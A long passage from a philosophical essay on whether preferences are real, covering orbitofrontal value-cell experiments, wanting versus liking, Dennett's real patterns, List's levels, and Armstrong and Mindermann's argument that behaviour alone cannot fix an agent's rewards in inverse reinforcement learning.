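The researchers found cells that behaved like this. Some other cells followed the value of one of the juices on offer, and others showed only which juice the monkey had chosen. The value cells responded the same way whichever side a juice appeared on and whichever way the monkey moved to choose it, so they weren't simply planning a movement.

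Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant for changes of menu* (2007) that the response to a juice typically stayed the same when the alternative changed. The Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (2007) compared this to a diner whose brain responds to steak the same way whether the other dish is salmon or lobster. Someone who always takes the option with the higher fixed value can't make circular choices like Mia's among her three drinks.

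The signal also seems to change with the animal's needs. According to *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, some of these cells respond to a smell that predicts a particular juice, and respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. In people, *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* reports that overlapping regions respond to the subjective value of money, tastes, smells and attractive faces. Activity in one part tracks the rate at which a person will trade money for a look at an attractive face.

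### Changing a choice with an electrode

None of this shows that the cells affect what the monkeys choose. The obvious test would be to stimulate the cells for grape juice and see whether the monkeys take more of it, but cells for different juices are mixed together, so an electrode excites both kinds at once.

Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, found a way round this. The cells adapt to the range of values on offer, so that a wide range and a narrow one produce about the same spread of firing. Extra firing should therefore count for more when the range is wide:

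added value = added firing × (range of values ÷ range of firing)

As an invented example, suppose both kinds of cell fire between 0 and 20 times a second, and that day juice A's value varies between 0 and 10 and juice B's between 0 and 4. If the electrode adds two spikes a second to every cell, A seems better by 2 × 10 ÷ 20 = 1, and B by only 2 × 4 ÷ 20 = 0.4. The monkey should then take A more often than usual.

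The researchers tested this in two monkeys, applying a weak current on about half of the trials. Over 96 sessions, choices tended to shift towards the juice with the wider range. The correlation between the shift and the difference in range was at least 0.34 on both measures. A correlation of 0.34 means that the difference in range accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation in the shifts, though the researchers call the correlation strong.

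To check whether confused monkeys had fallen back on the juice they usually took, the researchers looked at 31 sessions in which the monkeys had split their choices almost evenly. The correlation there was higher, at least 0.45. The direction of the effect is better evidence than its size, because jogging someone's elbow also changes what they pick up but doesn't favour whichever drink has varied more in value that day.

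When the monkeys saw the offers one after the other, a stronger current instead pushed them away from whichever offer they were seeing. Strong stimulation during the second offer, when the monkeys could compare the two, also made their choices more erratic. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, a later paper from 2022, reports that weak stimulation can disrupt the comparison without changing the offers' values. That fits the idea that monkeys first value the options and then compare them. Someone who equates preferences with choices would have no reason to expect these two steps.

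### Do the cells carry values at all?

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain may not normally use values, where a value is a single number for a thing's worth on a scale that covers every kind of good. An early abstract of their paper, in Marginal Revolution's *Does economic value reside in the brain?* (2020), raised the possibility that the brain doesn't represent value. In the published version, they accept that people can work out values when they need them, and deny only that people do so by default.

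Many choices don't require such a number. Someone offered an orange or a car can choose at once, depending on whether they are thirsty or need to get somewhere. In laboratory studies, people comparing several options tend to look up one feature for all of them before looking up the next. They can then choose without giving any option an overall score, like the car buyer who picks whichever car is better in more respects.

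Signals that correlate with value can also arise in a system that never computes value. Hayden and Niv give the example of a swarm of bees choosing a site for a hive. Sites differ in about 20 ways that matter, but a scout checks only three or four of them, and badly. She then advertises the site to the others if it seems good enough. Her signal is weakly related to the site's quality, and the decision comes mostly from each site's supporters recruiting more supporters. Someone recording from scouts would find "value signals", although no bee had assessed a site as a whole.

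The recordings can be interpreted in other ways too. Most cells in the orbitofrontal cortex show no relation to value, and of the rest, some fire more as value rises and others fire less. In a 1999 study, cells responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found more stable responses, but Hayden and Niv think most findings point to a signal that depends on what else is available. If so, the cells may reflect the result of a comparison rather than the values that went into it.

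The experiment by Ballesta and colleagues doesn't settle whether the brain values both juices on a common scale, because it depends on cells adapting to the range of values on offer. In the invented example, one unit of value corresponds to two spikes a second for juice A and five for juice B. A brain that compared only the firing rates would overrate B. Some other part of the circuit would have to correct for the ranges, so we can't read any common scale from these cells alone.

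Alternatively, the cells may identify the options without valuing them. If an experiment uses only four amounts of juice, some cells may respond most to the largest amount by chance. Hayden and Niv propose showing a monkey two pictures together, each promising 0.05 ml, in a combination it has never seen. If the cells carry values that add up, they should respond roughly as they do to one picture promising 0.10 ml. As far as the two neuroscientists knew, nobody had tried this. The closest experiment may be from 2019, when Alexandre Pastor-Bernier and colleagues offered monkeys bundles of two drinks. Some cells responded similarly to bundles with different contents that the monkeys valued equally. Cells that only identified the contents would be unlikely to do that.

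Hayden and Niv also raise a problem that no recording could solve. If some cells' activity matched an animal's choices perfectly, it might represent values or a tendency to choose, and nobody could tell which. If the activity sometimes did not match the choices, nobody would have an independent measure of value to show whether the activity or the choices reflected it correctly. This is awkward for neuroeconomists, who want to find value as something distinct from choice. It matters less to a reductionist about preferences, who could be content with cells that rank the options and help cause the choice, whatever they are called.

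### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

Hayden and Niv propose instead that animals learn a policy, a set of tendencies to act in certain ways in certain situations. In one well-known learning program, a part called the critic predicts how much reward a situation will bring. Another part, the actor, becomes more likely to repeat an action that turns out better than predicted and less likely to repeat one that turns out worse.

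Suppose four levers give one, two, three and three drops of juice. After enough practice, the actor's tendencies to press them might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. It gets as much juice as possible, but nothing in it shows that the second lever is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

An experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues (2015) suggests that people sometimes learn in this way. Participants learned which of two options more often brought a reward and, separately, which of two others less often brought a loss. When they later had to choose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the losing ones, they tended to take the losing one, although the rewarding one was clearly worth more. They had learned to pick the losing option and avoid the rewarding one, and seem to have carried these tendencies over to the new choice.

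But Palminteri's team explained the result by proposing that people learn values relative to the other outcomes in the same setting, so a small loss feels like a success among larger losses. The experiment is evidence against a fixed scale for all goods, but not against every kind of inner evaluation.

The policy account involves values too. The critic has to predict total reward, and if rewards include juice, warmth and rest, it needs some way to add them together. Hayden and Niv accept that such models assume a common currency in this sense, but add that its values needn't be consistent in the way economists require.

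Researchers have also tried switching off the orbitofrontal cortex, with conflicting results. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, silenced the inner part of the region in rats. This didn't change the rats' economic choices, and neither had silencing the outer part in earlier work. The method did work, because silencing the inner part disrupted the same rats' performance in a task where each reward took more effort than the last. But *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* reports that silencing part of the region disrupted choices in mice. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats needed both a part of the orbitofrontal cortex and a deeper area connected to it for economic choices.

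Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, write that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between things whose value they have already experienced. They describe an emerging view that it represents the structure of a task or environment, which helps an animal predict what will happen. This makes it unlikely that the orbitofrontal cortex stores every preference, though the brain could still evaluate options elsewhere or across several regions.

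### Wanting without liking

Even a perfect value signal might not capture everything people mean by "preference". *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* notes that "subjective value" in economics refers to what someone chooses, not how pleasant they find it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued since the 1990s that wanting a thing and liking it depend on different brain mechanisms.

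Berridge judges whether rats like a taste by their facial expressions. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. Dopamine is a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to each other. When Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' brains, the rats stopped eating and would have starved with food beside them. But they still licked their lips when someone put sugar water in their mouths. In other experiments, electrical stimulation made rats eat more without any sign that they enjoyed the food more.

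*Economic and social values in the brain*, a review of research on people with brain damage, distinguishes between the value of a reward when someone receives it, the value they expect from it, and the value that guides their choice.

Wanting something, expecting to enjoy it and enjoying it usually go together, so one word is enough. When they don't, as when a smoker badly wants a cigarette but gets little pleasure from it, the question of what someone "really" prefers may have no single answer. This counts against the idea that "preference" names one mechanism, but it doesn't show that the word names nothing. The word "jade" still refers to something, even though jade turned out to be two different minerals.

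### Preferences before beliefs

Animals much simpler than rats and monkeys might have preferences. In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, the philosopher David Spurrett argues that preferences could have evolved before beliefs. He defines a preference as a state that ranks the actions available to an animal, given what the animal detects in its surroundings and its own body.

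Part of his case rests on the shape of bodies. An animal with a separate limb for every task would be enormous and would hardly ever use many of its parts. Real animals use the same limbs for several tasks, and some of those tasks conflict. A dog can't walk and scratch itself at the same time, for example. Fixed reflexes can settle some of these conflicts. But the advantages and disadvantages of each action change with hunger, thirst and danger, and an animal that ranks its actions by what they are likely to bring will use its limbs more efficiently.

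Spurrett's main argument that such a ranking doesn't require beliefs starts from programs that learn from reward without any model of their surroundings. In its simplest form, the rule is

new expectation = old expectation + step × (reward received − old expectation)

If a program estimates that an action will yield two drops of juice and it yields six, the error is four drops. A program that corrects its estimate by a quarter of the error will raise it to three drops. With enough practice, it can learn which action is best in each situation, although it can't predict how its actions will change the world. Recordings from cells that release dopamine suggest that brains use a similar error signal. The cells respond to unexpected signs that a reward is coming, but not to a reward the animal already expected.

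Spurrett argues that detecting something isn't enough for belief, so an animal can drink when it is thirsty without believing that it is thirsty. A belief-like state should remain available after its cause has gone, and should be able to guide more than one kind of action. Sea slugs can learn from reward, but researchers haven't found them doing anything that requires stored information of this sort. Spurrett also warns that some learning programs are given more information than is apparent. A chess program, for example, usually receives the position of every piece, so it doesn't have to distinguish a bishop from a pawn by sight.

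Spurrett claims only that preferences could have come first, but his account still reverses Eby's picture of creatures that know things but prefer nothing. Keeping a model of the world uses resources, and an animal gains nothing from the model unless it affects what the animal does.

Spurrett also counts a learned policy as a set of preferences, while Hayden and Niv offer it as an alternative to values. Both can be right, because ranking actions requires much less than assigning a number to every good. But the actor with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0 ranks one lever above the rest and doesn't rank the other three against each other, so a policy may contain fewer preferences than Spurrett suggests.

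### What would it mean if there were no common scale?

If further experiments confirm that monkeys' brains contain values that rank the options, change with need and help to produce choices, then monkeys have the kind of state that eliminativists deny, and it would be odd if people lacked it. But the finding might apply mainly to the laboratory, where a monkey chooses between the same two juices some 500 times in a session and has good reason to work out what they are worth.

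If Hayden and Niv are right, a preference isn't normally a position on an inner scale, and utility numbers don't measure a quantity in the brain. Many economists would hardly mind. Milton Friedman compared people to an expert billiards player who makes his shots as if he had worked out the geometry. Reductionists could still say that a preference is a learned ranking of actions, or a comparison people make when they need it. Hayden and Niv themselves write that people may know they prefer an orange to an apple without consulting an inner scale.

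Eby would have more support if policies, or learned tendencies to act in certain situations, explained everything. A creature with nothing else would be quite like Alexander's robot, except that experience had written its program. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested whether rats were like this. They taught rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made them ill after eating the pellets somewhere else. A rat with only a tendency to press should have kept pressing until it learned that the lever now brought something unpleasant. Instead, the rats immediately pressed less, even though the lever no longer delivered anything. But Adams found that rats with much longer training kept pressing. The same movement can therefore come from habit in one rat and from expecting and still wanting the pellet in another.

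## Can a preference be real without being basic?

If neuroscientists could explain, cell by cell, every time a trained rat pressed a lever for food, they would not need the word "want". An eliminativist would conclude that the rat never wanted the food, while a reductionist would conclude that the neuroscientists had found out what its wanting consists of. Both can accept the same neuroscience, so more of it won't settle their disagreement.

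### Rainbows and gnomes

John Keats complained in his poem *Lamia* that science would unweave the rainbow and empty the mines of gnomes. Yudkowsky answered him in *Explaining vs. Explaining Away*, a LessWrong essay from March 2008. Science showed that the gnomes had never existed, but rainbows still existed after physicists explained them by the way sunlight bends inside drops of water. Yudkowsky thought that when physicists say there are no fundamental rainbows, people like Keats hear that there are no rainbows.

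Eby used this distinction to support his own view. He wrote that people who are afraid to change their preferences are worrying that the truth will destroy gnomes and fairies that were never there. He could therefore accept everything Yudkowsky said about rainbows and still hold that preferences, like gnomes, do not exist.

Something can be explained in more basic terms and still be real, if the explanation includes something that behaves as people said it did. Miners thought that gnomes were small people who knocked on the rock, but the knocking came from shifting stone, and nothing underground resembles a small person. The explanation of the rainbow, however, does include something that behaves as people said rainbows behave, appearing opposite the sun with red on the outside. Preferences are like rainbows if a full account of Mia includes something that does what people expect a preference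 to do.

### Predicting a chess computer

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett relies on a distinction between three ways of predicting what something will do. From the "physical stance", one works out a chess computer's next move from its circuits and the laws of physics. From the "design stance", one reads the program and assumes that the machine works as its makers intended. From the "intentional stance", one treats the computer as a rational agent that knows where the pieces are and wants to win, and works out what such an agent would play. The intentional stance is the quickest method and the most likely to go wrong, but Dennett thought it could usually rule out about nine in ten legal moves.

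Dennett sometimes applied the intentional stance even to thermostats, according to the London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark*. Observers adopt stances, so this may sound like Eby's view, but Dennett also asked why the method works. Anyone can predict that a man will duck if you throw a brick at him, without tracing the light to his eyes or the signals to his muscles. If people's behaviour had no order in it, no method of predicting it would succeed.

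Dennett printed six pictures of 900 black and white dots to show what such order might be. His program drew five black bars in each picture and then changed some dots at random. The bars were almost perfect in the clearest picture and invisible in the worst.

One way to send someone an exact copy is to list the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). If the picture is clear, it is shorter to describe the bars and then list the dots that don't fit. This saves nothing with the worst picture, because it has too many exceptions. By Dennett's test, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the full list, whether or not anybody can find that description.

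The sender can't get around this by naming one of the pictures "Fred" and sending only the name, because the sender and receiver would need a name for every picture they might want to send. With 2⁹⁰⁰ possible pictures, the names would have to be as long as the lists.

### When "it wants" saves nothing

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose someone has noted 1,000 times whether a heater was on or off. A friend already has the temperature at each of those times and asks for the on-off readings. Listing them takes 1,000 bits. But the switch closes below 20 degrees and opens above it, except in 1 per cent of the readings, when it sticks. So it is enough to send this rule and a list of the exceptions. If a share p of n readings are exceptions, and they occur at random, the list takes about

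n × [p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))]

bits. For n = 1,000 and p = 0.01, that is about 81 bits. Even if stating the rule takes another 100, the saving is large, so by Dennett's test the pattern is real.

Saying "It wants the room to be at 20 degrees" would not shorten the message any further. To work out the readings from that sentence, the friend would also need the rule about the switch, which tells them what the heater does when the room is too cold. The exceptions would still take 81 bits.

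Suppose a rat runs through 100 mazes, with the food in a different place each time. In each maze it comes to ten junctions and turns left or right, so listing its turns takes 1,000 bits. A habit such as "left at the first junction" doesn't shorten the list much, because the way to the food keeps changing. But if the friend has plans of the mazes, and the rat takes the shortest open way to the food at 95 per cent of the junctions, listing the exceptions takes only about 286 bits. The sender has to state the rule just once, however many mazes follow.

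An eliminativist can fairly reply that "the rat takes the shortest open path through the maze to the food" describes behaviour. But suppose the rat also swims when the experimenter floods the maze, digs when the food is under sand, and stays put when it has just eaten. The short way to describe all this is to mention what the rat wants and knows, by saying that when it is hungry, it does whatever it has learned will get it food.

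The overtrained rats in Adams's experiment kept pressing the lever for pellets that had made them ill, so "it presses the lever" describes them more briefly and accurately than a preference would.

One LessWrong commenter thought that people mostly go round in circles day after day, so anyone who hopes to predict them should talk about their tendencies and not their goals. A comment on the LessWrong post *To what degree do we have goals* takes a middle position. Predicting people by maximising an exact utility function is hopeless, but so is listing all their behaviours with full accuracy. People can cooperate because they make decisions in ways that work well enough and that others can roughly predict. The shortest good description of Mia probably includes both habits and wants.

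### A chess player made of squares

Dennett's best-known example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At every tick of a clock, each cell obeys the same rule:

- If exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, it stays as it is.
- If exactly three are on, it will be on.
- Otherwise it will be off.

Five cells in the right arrangement form a "glider". After four ticks the same shape reappears one cell further along a diagonal, although no cell has moved. Someone who knows this can predict where the glider will be after 400 ticks without applying the rule to any cell, if nothing gets in its way.

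Gliders and similar shapes can, in principle, make up a working computer, which could play chess against itself. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-copying machine containing such a computer would need about ten trillion cells. At a millimetre per cell, the screen would be three kilometres across. Predicting the next move from the rule alone would mean following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. Someone who realised that the cells were playing chess could predict the move in their head by looking for a good one, and would often be right.

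This world's basic rule involves only cells that go on and off, so one could say, in Eby's style, that the world has no chess players. But many different arrangements of cells would lead to the same chess move, and it is hard to say what those arrangements have in common without mentioning chess.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if the brain contains matching structures, something like sentences. Dennett disagreed. He made a second set of pictures by scattering dots more thickly around five positions. A program then picked small strips at random and gave every dot in a strip the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp bars appeared, although no step had drawn an edge. In the same way, a bird's wing follows the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. If Dennett is right, Mia can prefer tea even if Hayden and Niv are right that her brain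 doesn't normally use a common scale of value.

A commenter made a similar point to Alexander, using the example of a compressed photograph. No bit in the file makes one pixel red and does nothing else, yet the picture has a red pixel. Preferences might be spread through the brain in the same way. Eby could answer that the pixel appears only when a program decodes the file, just as preferences appear only when an observer interprets behaviour. But Mia doesn't need an observer to decode her brain, because her own nerves and muscles turn its state into the movement of reaching for tea.

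Predicting people by their preferences mostly works, so another commenter challenged eliminativists to produce a model that predicts better. Churchland expected neuroscience to provide one. Dennett agreed that a detailed enough account of the brain would predict things that talk of beliefs and wants misses. But if that account is hardly shorter than a list of everything the brain does, people have little reason to give up talk of beliefs and wants.

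### Facts about particles and facts about people

The philosopher Christian List has worked out formally how facts about agents could depend on physical facts without being the same facts. In his framework, set out in *Levels* (List, 2019), each level has its own set of possible worlds. A physical world settles every physical fact. A world at the agential level, where we describe people and their choices, settles what everyone believes, wants and does, and leaves the particles open. A function σ links the two sets:

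σ: physical worlds → agential worlds

Because σ is a function, it maps each physical world to exactly one agential world, so Mia's preference can't change unless something physical changes. This dependence is called supervenience. Several physical worlds may map to the same agential world, since Mia could prefer tea whether or not a particular neuron is firing. List also requires every agential world to have at least one physical world mapped to it, which rules out preferences with no physical basis. The fact that Mia prefers tea then corresponds to the set of all physical worlds in which she does, however different they are.

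The framework also allows Mia to have options to rank even if physics is deterministic. List and Pivato (2015), in *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics*, call a system deterministic if its history up to any moment allows only one continuation. Suppose that two physical histories correspond to the same agential history, in which Mia has just sat down in front of tea and coffee. The laws of physics lead from one physical history to her taking tea and from the other to her taking coffee. The agential history then has two continuations, although each physical history has only one. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, points out that this works only if the levels are distinct. An opponent can add that Mia has only one physical history, so only one drink was ever physically possible.

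List also argues that a language commits its users to a set of facts. Anyone who takes "Mia prefers tea" to be true or false must accept that some fact determines which. But Eby refuses to take such sentences at face value, and people once talked about storm gods just as confidently. If we defined Zeus as angry exactly when it thunders, even his anger would supervene on the weather. The mathematics shows how preferences could be real in a physical world, but not that they are. In *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality* (2022), List himself asks whether levels of explanation match levels of reality.

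The case for preferences therefore depends on explanations needing them, which Gebharter lists as one of the account's assumptions. Mapping Ignorance's *Why emergent levels will not save free will (1)* criticises List but accepts part of this argument, agreeing that nobody could learn about flowers from complete information about particles alone. List makes the same point about a taxi driver, whose behaviour we explain by his intentions.

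### A stricter test

The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a test in 2007 that requires a pattern to be indispensable. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, quotes their definition, which comes to this:

- The pattern supports predictions about cases nobody has yet observed.
- A model of it carries information about the data with less "logical depth" than a full list. Logical depth is roughly the amount of computing it takes to produce something from its shortest description.
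- No physically possible device could make the same predictions from another real pattern with less logical depth.

The heater's supposed want fails this test because the rule about the switch is simpler and predicts the same readings. The rat's desire for food passes unless someone finds a simpler pattern that also predicts the swimming and digging.

McAllister thinks that no such test can work. Any set of measurements can be written as

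data = pattern + remainder

for any pattern one likes. Oceanographers, for instance, find several patterns in the height of the sea. It is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, because the Earth spins, and about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because gravity varies. At the Panama Canal, the Pacific end is about 20 centimetres higher than the Atlantic end. Much of what is noise to someone studying one of these patterns is evidence to someone studying another. McAllister concludes that every pattern in the data is a trace of something in the world, so all patterns are equally real.

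This would make preferences real, but it would also give Mia a real tendency to drink in honour of Jupiter if anyone fitted one to her record. McAllister reaches his conclusion partly by arguing that a pattern that predicts badly still fits the new data, only with more noise, and that any limit on noise is arbitrary. But one limit isn't arbitrary. If the heater is on half the time and a rule about it is wrong half the time, listing the exceptions takes as many bits as listing every reading, so the rule saves nothing. A rule that is wrong 45 per cent of the time saves only about 7 bits in 1,000 readings, fewer than it takes to state the rule. Over 100,000 readings it would save about 720.

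His stronger point about compression is that other causes can hide a real pattern. If a doctor forbids Mia to drink tea and she obeys, knowing that she prefers tea doesn't help to shorten a record of what she drinks. She still prefers it, and would choose it if the doctor allowed it. So a test for preferences has to include the choices people would make in other circumstances, as Thoma's account of preferences does.

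### Would a cleverer observer do without them?

Talk of preferences is useful to people who can't compute what every particle will do. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to Daniel Dennett that an alien who could do this would not need the intentional stance, the practice of predicting behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires. If so, preferences might just be a prediction aid for those who can't do the computation.

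*Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, an article in the Spanish journal Daímon, describes a thought experiment from Dennett's essay "True Believers" in which aliens watch a stockbroker order some shares. They can predict exactly how his fingers will dial and how his vocal cords will vibrate. Dennett argued that they would still miss a real pattern unless they also saw that countless other movements, by the broker or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. They could discover this pattern by computing all those cases and comparing the results, but that would not show that they could do without it.

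Human limits explain why we look for certain patterns, but not why those patterns exist. Dennett accepted that creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns that people miss, and added that those patterns would have been there all along. A rainbow appears in a different place to each viewer, but the viewers aren't imagining it, since a camera can photograph it.

An observer could still cheat with a contrived enough code. One could read a whole game of chess into the vibrations of a rock, for example, but the code itself would have to contain the moves. Millhouse (2021) therefore proposes to judge a pattern by how hard it is to interpret the physical system as having it. If the system really has the pattern, a short program can do the interpreting. He thinks this commits him to a much stronger realism than Dennett's. Researchers have also proposed formal measures of agency,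 which face a similar difficulty about observers.

### Two accounts of Ella

Dennett conceded that two different patterns may fit the same person. Suppose Brown and Jones each have an account of what Ella believes and wants. The accounts agree on most things but sometimes lead to different predictions. Brown wrongly predicts what she will order in a restaurant, and treats the error as noise. He also predicts that she will kill herself. Jones doesn't predict this, and if it happens, he can treat it as one of the errors he always expected to make. Over many years both men might predict equally well. Dennett thought that in such a case no deeper fact would settle which account described her real beliefs, and that the choice would be up to the observer.

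This is close to what Eby said about all preferences. Davidson, who shared much of Dennett's view, was less worried. He compared rival interpretations of a person to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for the same temperature. Dennett rejected the comparison because Brown and Jones disagree about what Ella will do, whereas switching between the two scales never changes what is being claimed about the weather.

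A better reply is that the observer's choice is limited. Both accounts predict Ella's behaviour much better than chance, so it contains at least two patterns, and wherever the accounts agree it doesn't matter which one an observer picks. Most other accounts would fail. Dennett also accepted that evidence from the last moments before Ella acted would favour Brown, but said that using it would mean leaving the intentional stance for a lower one. A reductionist has no reason to refuse that evidence. If Ella's preferences consist in states of her brain, a closer look at her brain may show that one man was wrong about them. However, a theorem about splitting behaviour into wants and ways of acting on them suggests that there may be far more than two candidates.

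### Convenient or real?

Even if talk of preferences is the shortest way to describe people, an eliminativist can reply that this only makes it convenient. Philosophers have had the same argument about centres of gravity. Peter Smith called them useful simplifications that are strictly false, while Fred Dretske thought they were real. Dennett compared centres of gravity with his "lost sock centre", the middle of the smallest sphere that would hold every sock he had ever lost. It is just as well defined, but nobody can predict anything with it. He thought it more useful to ask which abstract things help to describe real forces and properties than whether abstract things exist in general.

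The physicist Pablo Echenique-Robba argues in *The relevance of ontological commitments* (2014) that belief in electrons is a working hypothesis, justified if it leads to theories that predict more, even though we may never be able to prove that electrons exist. He adds that even if "electron" only sums up information about something unknown, that information must be closely related to whatever is there. By this standard, belief in preferences needs no stronger proof than belief in electrons, but it must lead to comparably successful predictions.

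A theory can predict well without being exactly true. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics, which Einstein's replaced, and economists build models of traders who know everything. These work because they are roughly right about something. The complete ranking that Hausman called an idealisation may likewise be useful because it is roughly right about preferences such as Mia's for tea.

Being able to change events is also different from describing them briefly. Dennett's example was a sign offering a free lunch, which would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. The sign's effect depends much more on what people take it to mean than on the colour of its letters, and one could add that it also depends on whether they are hungry. Someone who knows what passers-by believe and want can therefore work out how to draw a larger crowd, and can test the answer by changing the sign. Astrologers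 also offer a detailed system of patterns, but Dennett remarked that people have got rich only by selling these patterns, not by betting on them.

His idea also gives Eby's psychology a different meaning. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image* argues that when people learn about their surroundings, their brains extract real patterns from what they sense. If so, when people's brains compress behaviour into wants, they may be detecting preferences rather than imagining them.

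### What Eby could still deny

Eby could accept most of this but insist that a shorter description is still a description, and that nobody is on the lizard's island to give one. The reductionist would answer that the lizard's movements allow a short description whether or not anyone gives it, just as 91 is divisible by seven whether or not anyone has done the division.

They would also disagree about what the word "preference" commits people to. Eby thought in ordinary use it implies a basic mental thing with a built-in link to its object, and if that is what it means, there are no preferences. A reductionist thinks people mean whatever it is about Mia that makes her reach for the tea, look for it when somebody has moved it, and feel disappointed when it has run out. On this view, people can be wrong about what preferences are and still have them, just as people who believed a rainbow was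 a solid arch had still seen a rainbow.

The disagreement affects what people should fear. Eby hoped his view would free them from the irrational fear that changing their preferences must lead to a bad future. He was right that such a change needn't lead to one, but if preferences help determine what people do, the fear is sometimes reasonable. If the man with a sister on Mars stopped caring whether she lived, he would choose Omega's chatbot, and she would die.

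## Can behaviour settle which preferences a system has?

Brown and Jones had different accounts of what Ella wanted, and both fitted her behaviour. One of Alexander's readers asked whether the same problem could arise with someone who definitely has a goal. In Connect Four, two players drop discs into an upright grid, and the first to get four in a row wins. If you had never heard of the game, but watched perfect players until you knew what they would do in every position, could you work out what they were trying to do?

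### Watching the game

Other readers thought behaviour could settle most of the question. One pointed out that the last move always completes a row of four, and no earlier move does, so completing a row evidently ends the game. But this reader left open whether the player who completes the row wins or loses. In Jenga, for example, the player who ends the game by knocking over the tower loses.

The moves in a game don't by themselves show whether completing a row of four wins or loses. If players keep building rows and blocking each other's, it seems obvious that a row wins. But two people who always made the worst possible move in a reversed game, where a row loses, would play just like perfect players of the ordinary game. Nobody would believe in such people, but to rule them out we have to assume that players are usually trying to win and are reasonably good at it.

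### A utility function for everything

In another LessWrong discussion, one participant gave a recipe for describing any system as maximising utility. List everything the system could do at a given moment, and let

u(action) = 1 if the system takes that action, and 0 if it doesn't.

The system then always takes the action with the highest utility. Its inventor thought this useful because it lets people compare humans and machines in the same terms.

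But the recipe works equally well for a falling stone, which gets 1 for falling and would get 1 for hovering if it hovered instead. Nobody can fill in the numbers without already knowing what the system does, so saying that it has a utility function in this sense adds nothing to a description of its behaviour and doesn't help to predict it.

The claim rules out more behaviour if the function may score only certain things. If functions may score only drinks, none fits Mia's circular choices among tea, coffee and juice. If a rat's function scores food rather than left or right turns, we can predict that the rat will change its route when somebody moves the food.

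### Three accounts of Ann

People also make mistakes, so to infer what they want from what they do, an observer has to know how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer could work out both at once. They were writing about inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to recover people's goals from their behaviour. They used three terms:

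- A policy, π, says what the person does in every situation.
- A reward, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, and represents what the person wants.
- A planner, p, turns a reward into a policy, and contains all the person's skill, habits and biases.

A planner p and a reward R fit the person if p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy. The observer is assumed to know the whole policy already, so watching for longer won't help.

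Their first theorem is that every possible reward fits every possible policy, given a suitable planner. The proof uses a planner p that ignores the reward and always produces the policy π, so p(R) = π for every reward R.

Suppose Ann takes tea when she could have coffee. Here are three pairs that fit:

| Account of Ann | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes tea and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Take whatever has the highest reward |
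| She hates tea and chooses badly | −1 | 0 | Take whatever has the lowest reward |
| She wants nothing and follows a rule | 0 | 0 | Take tea |

Further observations of Ann don't rule out any of these accounts. If she crosses town for a cup of tea, then on the second account she has gone to great trouble to get what she hates. If she says that she loves tea, then on that account she misreports her preferences as well as acting against them. The third account doesn't require her to choose badly, because if nothing matters to her, no choice is better than any other. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) lists this all-zero reward among those that can explain the same behaviour.

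This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to give Ann what she wants. Suppose one drink is worth 1 to her and the other −1, but her host doesn't know which is which. If he brings the wrong one, she is 2 worse off than she could have been. If he tosses a coin, she is on average 1 worse off, whichever drink she likes. He can't guarantee a smaller average loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general result: someone who knows nothing about the reward can never rule out a loss of at least half the greatest possible.

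### Why the simplest account doesn't win

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Surprisingly, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference doesn't help identify a system's preferences from its behaviour. They measure a thing's complexity by the length, written K, of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Any pair that fits Ann also produces her policy, since one only has to run the planner on the reward. So

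K(policy) ≤ K(any pair that fits) + a little

But a short program can also turn the policy into the account on which Ann wants nothing and follows a rule, where the rule is simply her policy. So

K(rule-following pair) ≤ K(policy) + a little

Together these mean that no pair can be much simpler than the rule-following one. No pair can be much simpler than the one with the trivial utility function, either. That function scores whatever Ann does as 1, and the pair always chooses the highest score.

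Reversing a pair costs almost nothing either. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

A program for the reversed pair needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so simplicity hardly distinguishes what Ann wants from what she most wants to avoid. How much longer that program is depends on the programming language. The argument assumes a language in which basic operations, such as finding the largest number in a list, take little space, rather than one invented so that the sensible pair takes a single symbol.

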